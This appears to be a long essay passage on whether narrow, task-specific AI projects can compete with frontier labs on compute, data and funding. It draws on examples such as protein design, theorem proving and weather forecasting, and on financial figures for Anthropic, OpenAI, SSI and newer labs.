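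DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its theorem prover from its own general model, DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-V3 breaks a theorem into smaller goals, which a small prover then tries to prove one at a time. The completed proofs became training material for the final system, a specialised version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. It solved 49 of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition.

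That lead among open provers lasted about three months. In July 2025 a Princeton-led group released Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 86 of the problems. The group started from Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A university team could therefore overtake an AI company at one task, but it needed another company's general model.

### BloombergGPT

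Bloomberg, which sells financial data, made the best-known attempt to train a specialised language model from scratch, announced in *BloombergGPT* (2023). About half of the training text was financial documents the company had collected over many years, and the rest was general text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training at 650,000 GPU-hours and $2.67 million, for a model with about 50 billion parameters and a dataset of 708 billion tokens. One pass through that dataset would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

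OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly a hundred times as much as Bloomberg's model. Within months, researchers compared the two on financial tests and found that GPT-4 did better on most of them, though it had no special training in finance.

Bloomberg's case is old by AI standards, but it shows a limit to the argument for owning the only good data. No lab could copy Bloomberg's private collection, yet news stories and company filings are similar to the text that general models already learn from, and a general model could answer most of the test questions without the collection. Private data probably protects a project better when it is unlike anything on the internet, as images of brain tissue are.

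### Biology

OpenAI's first protein model, GPT-4b micro, also began as a general one. The company started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, then trained it mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and tokenised structural data. GPT-4o itself was the most expensive part, and OpenAI had already paid for it. OpenAI developed the protein model with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing and used the model to redesign proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. OpenAI found scaling laws like those for language models, which let the team test ideas on small models before training the final one.

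GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI announced in April 2026, is a specialised model that helps biologists review literature, analyse data and query scientific databases. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, it scored 75.1%, against 73.2% for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model from the month before. The gain from specialisation was small, and OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, only a week after GPT-Rosalind. Only customers approved by OpenAI can use GPT-Rosalind, so a narrow project could not count on getting access.

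By November 2026 OpenAI was using its general models to design proteins directly. Its announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports laboratory evidence of binding to all five target proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to a target. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

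RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023, had a reported rate of 19%. The two experiments used different targets, so the comparison is rough. Some newer specialised tools have higher reported rates than RFdiffusion, which suggests that the general model was further behind the best ones. RFdiffusion's developers saved effort by fine-tuning an earlier network for predicting protein structure, but that network had been trained on protein data, not internet text.

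General models are catching up here as well. MotifBench is a computer test in which a design has to include a given structural feature. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs on this test, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's advantage in a laboratory. Anthropic's general models have designed binding proteins that worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

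If the internal model's result holds up, RFdiffusion will have stayed ahead of general models for more than three years, much longer than o1-ioi did. Even then, researchers may keep using specialised and general models together, as OpenAI did in its experiment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use the language models for different jobs, including reading papers and writing code.

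### Where dedicated models still lead

General training seems to matter little for weather forecasting. The input is a grid of temperatures, winds and pressures, so knowledge from web pages doesn't help much. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of global atmospheric records and beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of the measures that DeepMind compared. Training took 32 of Google's AI chips about four weeks, or at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training Grok 4 took more than 20,000 times as much compute.

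GraphCast came from DeepMind, which is part of a frontier lab's parent company, but a public institution has also built a learned forecasting model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own model into regular service in February 2025. The centre had the essential data before DeepMind did, because it had produced the historical records that GraphCast learned from.

Stockfish, the leading chess program, is an even cheaper example. Volunteers maintain it, and it is free and runs on an ordinary phone. DeepMind's AlphaZero easily beat it in 2017. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so other volunteers rebuilt it from the published description and trained their version on donated computers. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network in 2020, and Stockfish has dominated computer chess since. The volunteers probably surpassed a frontier lab's system at a single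 task with a tiny fraction of the lab's money, though it helped that DeepMind had moved on to other problems.

The closest case to a real narrow project may be the proofreading of brain maps, where a small network beat two closed general models on mouse tissue. All three fields have large or carefully labelled datasets, clear ways to score an answer, and inputs that look nothing like ordinary writing. A safety task is less likely to have all of these. The labs have also had little commercial reason to build a better chess program, but they would have a reason to compete with a project whose result threatened their business.

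A project with the best model for one task may not stay ahead, because general models can use specialised ones. A general model that can run software can run Stockfish, and OpenAI's protein experiment used specialised models for the steps that GPT-6.2 did not handle. If a narrow project publishes its model, a lab can add that skill to its own system with little effort. That would be welcome if the skill were a defence, but worrying if it sped up the development of the general system that the project wanted to guard against.

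### How far open-weight models trail

A project whose task does need general knowledge can start from an open-weight model. The best available measure of how far behind closed models it would start comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, took each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

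On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that the labs have built but not released, so open-weight models are further behind what a lab can use internally.

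The lag depends a good deal on the subject:

| What the test measured | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2026 | Raschka | about 3 months |
| Overall score, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Understanding of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

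Barry's cybersecurity figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open-weight models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a shorter lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models seem to trail by more in cybersecurity than they do overall, which matters because finding and fixing security holes is one of the more plausible tasks for a defensive project.

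Published tests may also overstate these models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material close to the public questions. A narrow project's own task would be more like a private test.

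A lag of three months, or even ten, is short compared with the years a small team would need to build a general model. But the lag grows for as long as the project keeps the same model. The Kimi model was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot AI released it, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If a project then spent a year adapting that model without switching to a newer one, its system's underlying general abilities would end up about 15 months behind the frontier. The project can avoid this by moving to a newer open-weight model every few months, if it has the resources to adapt each one.

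### Fine-tuning against pretraining

Ficek and colleagues published enough detail for a rough estimate of the cost. Before the contest version, they fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra on 477,642 worked solutions by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On IOI problems, that model's answers had an average length of about 120,000 tokens. If the training solutions were equally long, there were about 57 billion tokens of them. Nemotron has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token, and the cost depends on the smaller number:

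6 × 55 billion × 57 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because many of the training problems were easier than IOI problems and would have had shorter solutions. The same calculation for the team's smaller model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 1.2 million solutions in three passes, gives 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The table compares these with the training of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 for which Epoch AI has a compute estimate. The assumptions are that every GPU ran at about 400 trillion operations a second, the speed the team measured for its smaller model, and cost $5 an hour.

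| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the smaller model | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 5,500 | $27,000 |
| Fine-tuning Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1.9 × 10²² | 13,000 | $66,000 |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $20 million |

Fine-tuning the larger model therefore took about 0.3% of the compute used to train a recent open-weight model, and about 1/26,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The dollar figures are much less certain than these ratios because prices vary and pretraining usually uses chips more efficiently.

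Other parts of the work can cost more than the fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the solutions, and generating 57 billion tokens at the speed Ficek's team got from its own contest model would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, or $108,000. Competing in the contest took up to 760 GPUs for ten hours, or as much as $38,000 for six problems. One successful attempt would cost about $200,000 in computing, before salaries and failed experiments.

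Even Nvidia's researchers used reinforcement learning only on the smaller model, because using it on the larger one would have exceeded their compute budget. Fine-tuning on solutions from stronger models had already raised the smaller model's score from 21.7% to 46.7% of the points, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. A project that wanted to go beyond what any existing model can do would have no stronger model to learn from, so it would probably depend much more on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

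### Inheriting a general system

Starting from a general model saves a project perhaps 99% of the compute, but that model has already been trained on the internet text that Yudkowsky's exception and STEM AI were meant to exclude. It has usually also learned to write software and carry out plans, and fine-tuning it on proteins doesn't remove these skills.

Some of those other skills are dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for security holes in the Firefox browser before users had received the updates. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the model's predecessor, refused none of the requests for help with hacking or potentially dangerous biology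 from the nonprofit SaferAI.

The project would also have trouble finding out what its model had learned. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A team that downloads such a model can't search all its training data for text about deception or computer hacking, as it could if it had trained the model itself. It has to test for such knowledge instead, and a test can miss an ability that the model doesn't display.

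The project can still argue that it has given a general system a limited task. It can cut the model off from the internet, let it produce only protein sequences, and switch it off when the work is done. These precautions are sensible, but a frontier lab could take them with its own model too, so any safety advantage would now come only from how the project used its model.

### Depending on other companies

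No one can take back a model that a project has already downloaded. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts this among the benefits of open weights, since the provider can't change the model or shut it down. The project still depends on future releases for newer models.

Few companies publish open-weight models near the frontier. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, has four entries for 2026, all from Z.ai or Moonshot AI. Companies also change their policies on publishing weights. Meta published the Llama models that many researchers relied on, but Epoch AI listed Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Other companies have become more open, such as Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

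Governments could close this route too. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that Washington had recently debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A safety project might even support such a ban despite relying on open weights itself, because anyone can misuse a public model and it can't be recalled.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed labs may pull ahead at work done by AI agents, partly by training directly on user feedback. It also predicts more investment in efficient open models for particular fields, because businesses want them for repetitive tasks. That investment would help a narrow project whose field had commercial customers, but few businesses would pay for a model whose purpose was to make AI less dangerous.

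If developers stopped releasing good open models, the project would fall further behind the labs every month. It could pay for access to a closed model instead, which would remove the lag but give the provider more control. A lab can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse a customer, and its terms usually forbid using the outputs to train a competing system. ARIA, a British government research agency, nevertheless decided to rely on frontier models for its AI safety work. That is reasonable if the labs and the project share the same goal, but labs would be unlikely to sell access to a project that aimed to stop them.

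### Making a general model narrow again

A project might answer the safety objection by removing the unwanted abilities after general pretraining. It could prune the model or use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. If either method worked reliably, the project would get the benefit of pretraining and still end up with a narrow system.

So far the evidence for this is weak. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model, they could not find a separate set of neurons for Python to keep. Unlearning is also unreliable. Researchers have often restored supposedly erased knowledge with a little further training, so the methods may hide knowledge more than they remove it. Fine-tuning is cheap, and restoring a skill the model once had is likely to be cheaper than teaching it a new one.

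It hardly matters whether a thief could restore the erased skills, because a thief who wanted a general model could download the original. The project mainly needs to know that its own system won't use those skills while it works. Skills that return only after deliberate retraining might be safe enough for that, as long as the project doesn't restore them by accident. Continued reinforcement learning on a difficult task could do this, since it rewards whatever helps, including skills that the developers thought they had removed.

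Training a model on filtered text would avoid the problem of removal. At the prices assumed above, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $20 million, less than the projected $30 million for mapping one small mammal's brain. The project would also have to pay for staff, trial runs and the preparation of trillions of tokens, and it would have to exclude much of the internet without losing the skills its task needs. Nobody has shown how much text a project could filter out before the model became too weak.

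The cheapest alternative is to use a general model only as a development tool. It can write code, label images or, as one did for AlphaProof, translate problems into a formal language. The project can then train a small new network on the results. The new network is never trained on internet text, and the finished system need not include the general model. This should work well for predicting protein structures or proofreading a brain map. It would not work for a system that has to read the scientific literature and decide which experiment to try next, because the new network would need most of the general knowledge the project was trying to leave out.

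## Company accounts: money and compute with and without a product

Nvidia's programming-contest system used roughly $200,000 of computing for one successful attempt. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 50,000 times as much. A narrow project can't match that total, but part of it goes to answering customers' questions, which adds little to the lab's research. Company accounts give a rough idea of the size of that part.

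### How sales pay for compute

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. In October 2026 it applied to sell its shares to the public, and on 2 November it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, about 12 times that of a year before. The second-quarter compute figure below comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The third-quarter figure comes from Epoch AI and may cover slightly more.

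| Billions of dollars | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 5.6 | nearly 10 |
| Other operating expenses | 5.0 | about 7.5 |
| Operating result | 0.97 profit | 0.57 loss |

For each dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic earned about $2.07 in the second quarter and $1.70 in the third. The figure fell mainly because chips were expensive at short notice. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the short-term bill at $5 billion. The third-quarter loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

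Customers have therefore paid for most of Anthropic's recent growth. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that investors have given the company $141 billion, of which it still has $131 billion. The quarter's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

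OpenAI has relied more on its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's accounts that put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at almost $21 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Close to half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

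A loss of that size would quickly bankrupt a company that could not raise more money. OpenAI can keep operating because investors expect its sales to grow, so its product helps it pay for compute even in years when sales don't cover the cost.

### Borrowing against future sales

Sales also help a lab get chips before it has the money to pay for them. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

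Forlini describes one part of this spending, a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies find the land, power and buildings for new data centres and then manage them. Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. A builder with a signed lease from a large, fast-growing customer can borrow much of the construction cost, so Anthropic and its shareholders don't have to put up that money at the start.

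Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute from growing, even though the labs' building plans cost far more than their current profits.

The arrangement is risky for the lab because its payments are fixed but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A narrow project would not face this risk, because nobody would let it sign such a contract. It would have to rent chips at short notice, at the prices that pushed Anthropic into a loss, so each dollar it spent would buy less compute than a frontier lab gets for the same money.

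A one-task project can find chips to rent. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves companies other than the top labs, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third every year.

### Safe Superintelligence's first $3 billion

Investors sometimes fund a lab that has no sales. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to work only on building a safe AI far more capable than any human, and to sell nothing until they had it.

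SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Later that year Meta tried to buy it. Sutskever refused, and Gross left to join Meta.

SSI's single goal is to build a general superintelligence, which could do almost any work that people pay for and would probably be the most valuable product in history. Its funding is evidence of what a famous researcher can raise without a product, but because that goal is so broad, it isn't evidence of what anyone would pay for a one-task system.

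### Sutskever's argument

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could tell a great idea from a fragile one without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever answered that SSI had more compute for research than people thought.

Other companies raise much more, he said, but they have earmarked a lot of it for inference. A company with a product also needs many engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend much of their time on features for that product. After subtracting all of this, he said, the difference in what remains for research is much smaller.

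Sutskever then argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computer. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, and he guessed that two current chips could match those 64. He accepted that more compute helps a company build the very best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach. But he thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right.

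Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that what matters is how a company uses its compute. OpenAI has more lines of work and kinds of data to handle, so its research compute is split into many small parts.

Patel also pointed out that the transformer became the standard design gradually, as it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

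### How labs divide their compute

The best public test of the first part of this argument is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending. OpenAI's financial documents, as reported in the press, showed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research compute cost at $2 billion and the total for research and training at $5 billion.

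Epoch AI has since published a similar breakdown for Anthropic in 2025, based on the company's projections near the end of that year.

| | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Both rows are approximate. The OpenAI documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last few months of 2024 are forecasts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training. The table also leaves out the inference Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models for its own products, but this doesn't affect the $5 billion, which is the number that matters for a competitor.

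Patel was right about the totals. If SSI had spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, all of it on compute, it would have spent $1 billion a year. That assumption is generous, because SSI also had to pay its staff. OpenAI spent 6.8 times as much on compute in 2024, and 5 times as much on research and training compute alone, so leaving out inference reduces the gap by only about a quarter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected research and training compute for 2025, the year Sutskever was speaking, was about $9 billion, or nine times SSI's annual figure.

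Sutskever's point about staff is stronger. In the third quarter of 2026, about 43% of Anthropic's operating expenses were for things other than compute. SSI has around 50 people and no customers, so it can spend a larger share of its money on chips. But a company with a ninth of the money can't close the gap by saving on salaries.

### One research bet against many

The stronger part of his case is that a frontier lab divides its research compute among many projects. Epoch AI's figures support this. GPT-4.5 was one of the biggest models that OpenAI trained in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the cost is

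65,000 × 120 × 24 × $2 ≈ $370 million

Even with the highest figure for everything, the total is about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The other models OpenAI released around that time were cheaper to train. Most of the money must therefore have gone on experiments, preparatory runs and unreleased models. Epoch AI found that final training runs also took a minority of research compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

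Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides up the experiments, but an invented example shows how the argument could work. If half of the $9 billion for 2025 went on product features and OpenAI split the rest equally between ten research directions, each direction would get $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion that SSI could spend on its one idea.

OpenAI would still have ten chances to SSI's one. If each direction had an independent 10% chance of producing the next great method, OpenAI would have a 65% chance of at least one success. SSI's single idea would need a 65% chance of success to match that, and few new ideas in machine learning justify that much confidence.

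This objection matters less to a narrow project than to SSI. Both SSI and OpenAI want the best general AI, so a success in any of OpenAI's ten directions hurts SSI. If a project is mapping brains or proving software secure, and only one of the ten directions helps with that, the other nine don't compete with it directly, although progress in them could still transfer to its task.

Sutskever's examples also suit a narrow project better than they suit SSI. At $2 an hour, renting 64 H100s for a month costs about $92,000, so a small team can afford to test many ideas at the scale used for the transformer in 2017. SSI then has to scale its idea until the resulting system beats every general model, while a narrow team has to scale only as far as its task requires. AlphaFold 2, for example, needed no more than 200 GPUs for a few weeks.

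The labs now spend much more than the 2024 and 2025 figures. No one has published a breakdown of compute spending for the third quarter of 2026, but a rough one is possible for Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, $17 billion of revenue would require $10.2 billion of inference, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $10 billion for the company's entire compute bill. Inference must therefore cost less per dollar of revenue now. If it costs 30 to 40 cents, between $3.2 billion and $4.9 billion is left for research that quarter.

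On the first assumption, customers use about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as Sutskever supposed when he made his argument. But three months of the remaining compute would cost more than all the money SSI had raised by then.

### Nvidia's investment in SSI

On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. SSI still had no product or revenue, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The company said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, and that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The deal also gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

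Neither company disclosed the amount. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, less than Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter.

In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to prove its approach. Eight months later it wanted ten times as much. The two statements are consistent if SSI has finished testing the idea and is starting to build the system, since he had said compute matters more at that stage. They also suggest that the stage that needs less compute is short for a lab that wants a general system.

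A tenfold increase in a year is faster than the frontier labs are growing. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If compute grows in line with spending, SSI would reduce Anthropic's lead by a factor of 2.5 during the year. But if SSI's compute then stayed level while Anthropic kept growing at the same rate, Anthropic would regain its full lead in about eight months. OpenAI would regain its lead in about 13 months. A lab with no sales has to persuade investors to pay for each increase, whereas Anthropic can use some of its revenue.

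Nvidia also has a commercial reason to invest in SSI. SSI will spend much of its money on chips, probably Nvidia's, so part of the investment comes back as sales. This reason would not apply to most narrow projects, because a project that needs 200 GPUs for three weeks would generate few chip sales.

SSI has not released anything since the deal. FutureSearch updated its analysis after mid-October 2026 and still describes SSI as a lab that deliberately ships nothing. Outsiders can't check whether the research was worth scaling. Sutskever has become less firm about the original plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, he said "maybe". He liked being insulated from the "rat race" of the market, but had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use before they can prepare for it. He also thought SSI might have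 to change course if the research took too long.

### Forecasts for six new labs

FutureSearch, which worked on the forecasts behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has estimated how much money and compute SSI and five other new labs will have by the end of 2028. Famous researchers founded most of them:

- Thinking Machines, under OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service for fine-tuning models and has released one of its own.
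- Reflection AI builds open-weight models.
- Ineffable Intelligence belongs to David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero. He wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data.
- Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean of Google started in August 2026, plans to automate research.
- AMI Labs is the company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence.

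The table gives FutureSearch's median forecasts, each followed by a range that appears to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It gives compute as the electrical power of the chips, in gigawatts (GW).

| Lab | Raised so far | Total raised by end of 2028 | Compute at end of 2028 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | about $8bn | $12.5bn ($8bn to $34bn) | 0.29 GW (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
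| Thinking Machines | over $2bn | $8.8bn ($2bn to $25bn) | 0.9 GW (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6bn | $7.6bn ($3bn to $18bn) | 0.12 GW (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | $4.5bn ($1.1bn to $15bn) | 0.16 GW (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | first round still open | $6.5bn ($0.8bn to $30bn) | 0.21 GW (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
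| AMI Labs | about $1bn | $2.6bn ($1bn to $9bn) | 0.028 GW (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

For comparison, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 GW in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was arguing that Anthropic was short of compute, so its estimate deserves some caution. Even the most optimistic figure in the compute column, 1.8 GW for Thinking Machines, is below what OpenAI said it had three years earlier. The gap in computing capacity would be smaller than the gap in power, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

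OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028, excluding inference, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. That is nearly ten times what FutureSearch expects SSI to have raised in total by then, and more than three times the top of FutureSearch's range for SSI. The projection is older than OpenAI's latest funding round and may be too high, since it assumes that sales almost double in 2028 and that OpenAI can still find $85 billion to cover that year's shortfall. Even half the projected spending would be almost five times what FutureSearch expects SSI to have raised.

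FutureSearch asked the same questions about every lab but explains little in its comparison about how it turned the evidence into numbers. Its ranges are wide enough to allow very different futures. The top of SSI's compute range is 18 times the bottom, and SSI's first frontier model could come any time from next year to 2039.

The definition of a frontier model also suits some labs better than others. A lab that publishes its models has to reach the top five on a recognised index, while FutureSearch would judge a lab that doesn't by press reports and expert opinion. FutureSearch admits that success at AMI Labs would hardly show up on these measures, because the lab is not trying to build a better language model. A narrow project would have the same problem, since it could solve protein design completely and still not count as having reached the frontier.

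Existing products give some idea of what a few billion dollars buys in general AI. Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, would score about 25 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Reflection AI's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October 2026, when fifth place required 54. Reflection AI rents its chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. All the money it has raised so far would cover about two and a half years of that rent.

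FutureSearch concludes that investors in these labs must expect progress at the frontier labs to level off, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before the new labs have anything serious. Sutskever holds a similar view, and told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out". But investors may instead be hoping that a large company will buy the lab for its staff, as Meta tried to do with SSI, in which case they could make money even if the research failed.

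### Narrow labs with something to sell

Companies with a narrower aim have raised less than SSI, but still a lot for scientific research. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started in September 2025 with $300 million. It is building automated laboratories in which AI systems propose new materials, robots make and test them, and the results become training data. One of its aims is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing ones. It has also worked with a chip manufacturer on overheating.

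Ricursive Intelligence uses AI to design computer chips. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, had developed a system at Google that lays out the parts of a chip. By January 2026, within months of its launch, the company had raised $335 million. It raised the last $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs drugs with successors to AlphaFold. It raised $600 million in March 2025. A year earlier, the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis had agreed to pay it a combined $82.5 million upfront, and almost $3 billion more if the work succeeded. Isomorphic could therefore earn money from a narrow system before any of its drugs reached patients.

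Sums like these could fund a lot of work in a narrow field. With $300 million, a project could pay for Marblestone and Payne's five-mammal brain-mapping programme twice, or for 15 training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's at the prices assumed earlier. The same amount is about 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter. If a task needs no more than this, a project does not need a frontier lab's budget to finish it.

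But these companies are not safety projects, and some of their work could increase the danger. Better chips make it cheaper to train general models, and the frontier labs are obvious customers for them. Ricursive's name refers to a loop in which AI designs better chips and the chips train better AI. Hubinger had the same worry about STEM AI.

### A task that nobody would buy

Narrow labs attract this money because investors can imagine selling the result. Ricursive, for example, is valued at $4 billion. If it has a one in ten chance of succeeding and is worth nothing otherwise, investors need it to be worth $40 billion on success to break even on average, before allowing for the time they wait for a return. A company could reach that value in an industry as large as chipmaking.

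If nobody would buy the finished system, investors would lose all their money even if the project were certain to succeed. Only people who want the result for its own sake, such as donors or governments, have a reason to fund it.

Some safety tasks have buyers. Banks, hospitals and software companies would pay for a tool that proved their programs free of security holes, and frontier labs might too. A project building such a tool could raise money as Periodic Labs did, though a frontier lab would then have a commercial reason to compete with it. Maps of mammal brains are harder to sell, because much of their value comes from being free to everyone.

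Pivotal acts are at the other extreme. A project to stop every company from building dangerous AI would be of no use to those companies, which are the richest potential customers, and Nvidia would be very unlikely to invest if the plan involved destroying GPUs.

Such a project could try to fund itself by selling something else. A team working on molecular machines might design drugs for a few years, as Isomorphic does, and spend the profits on its main task. The drug work would also produce useful laboratory data, but it would bring back the pressures that Sutskever wanted to avoid. Customers would want better drugs, competitors would force the team to keep up, and investors would ask why part of their money was going to a task with no market. The project would have to keep its owners committed to that task for years, even when drug design was much more profitable.

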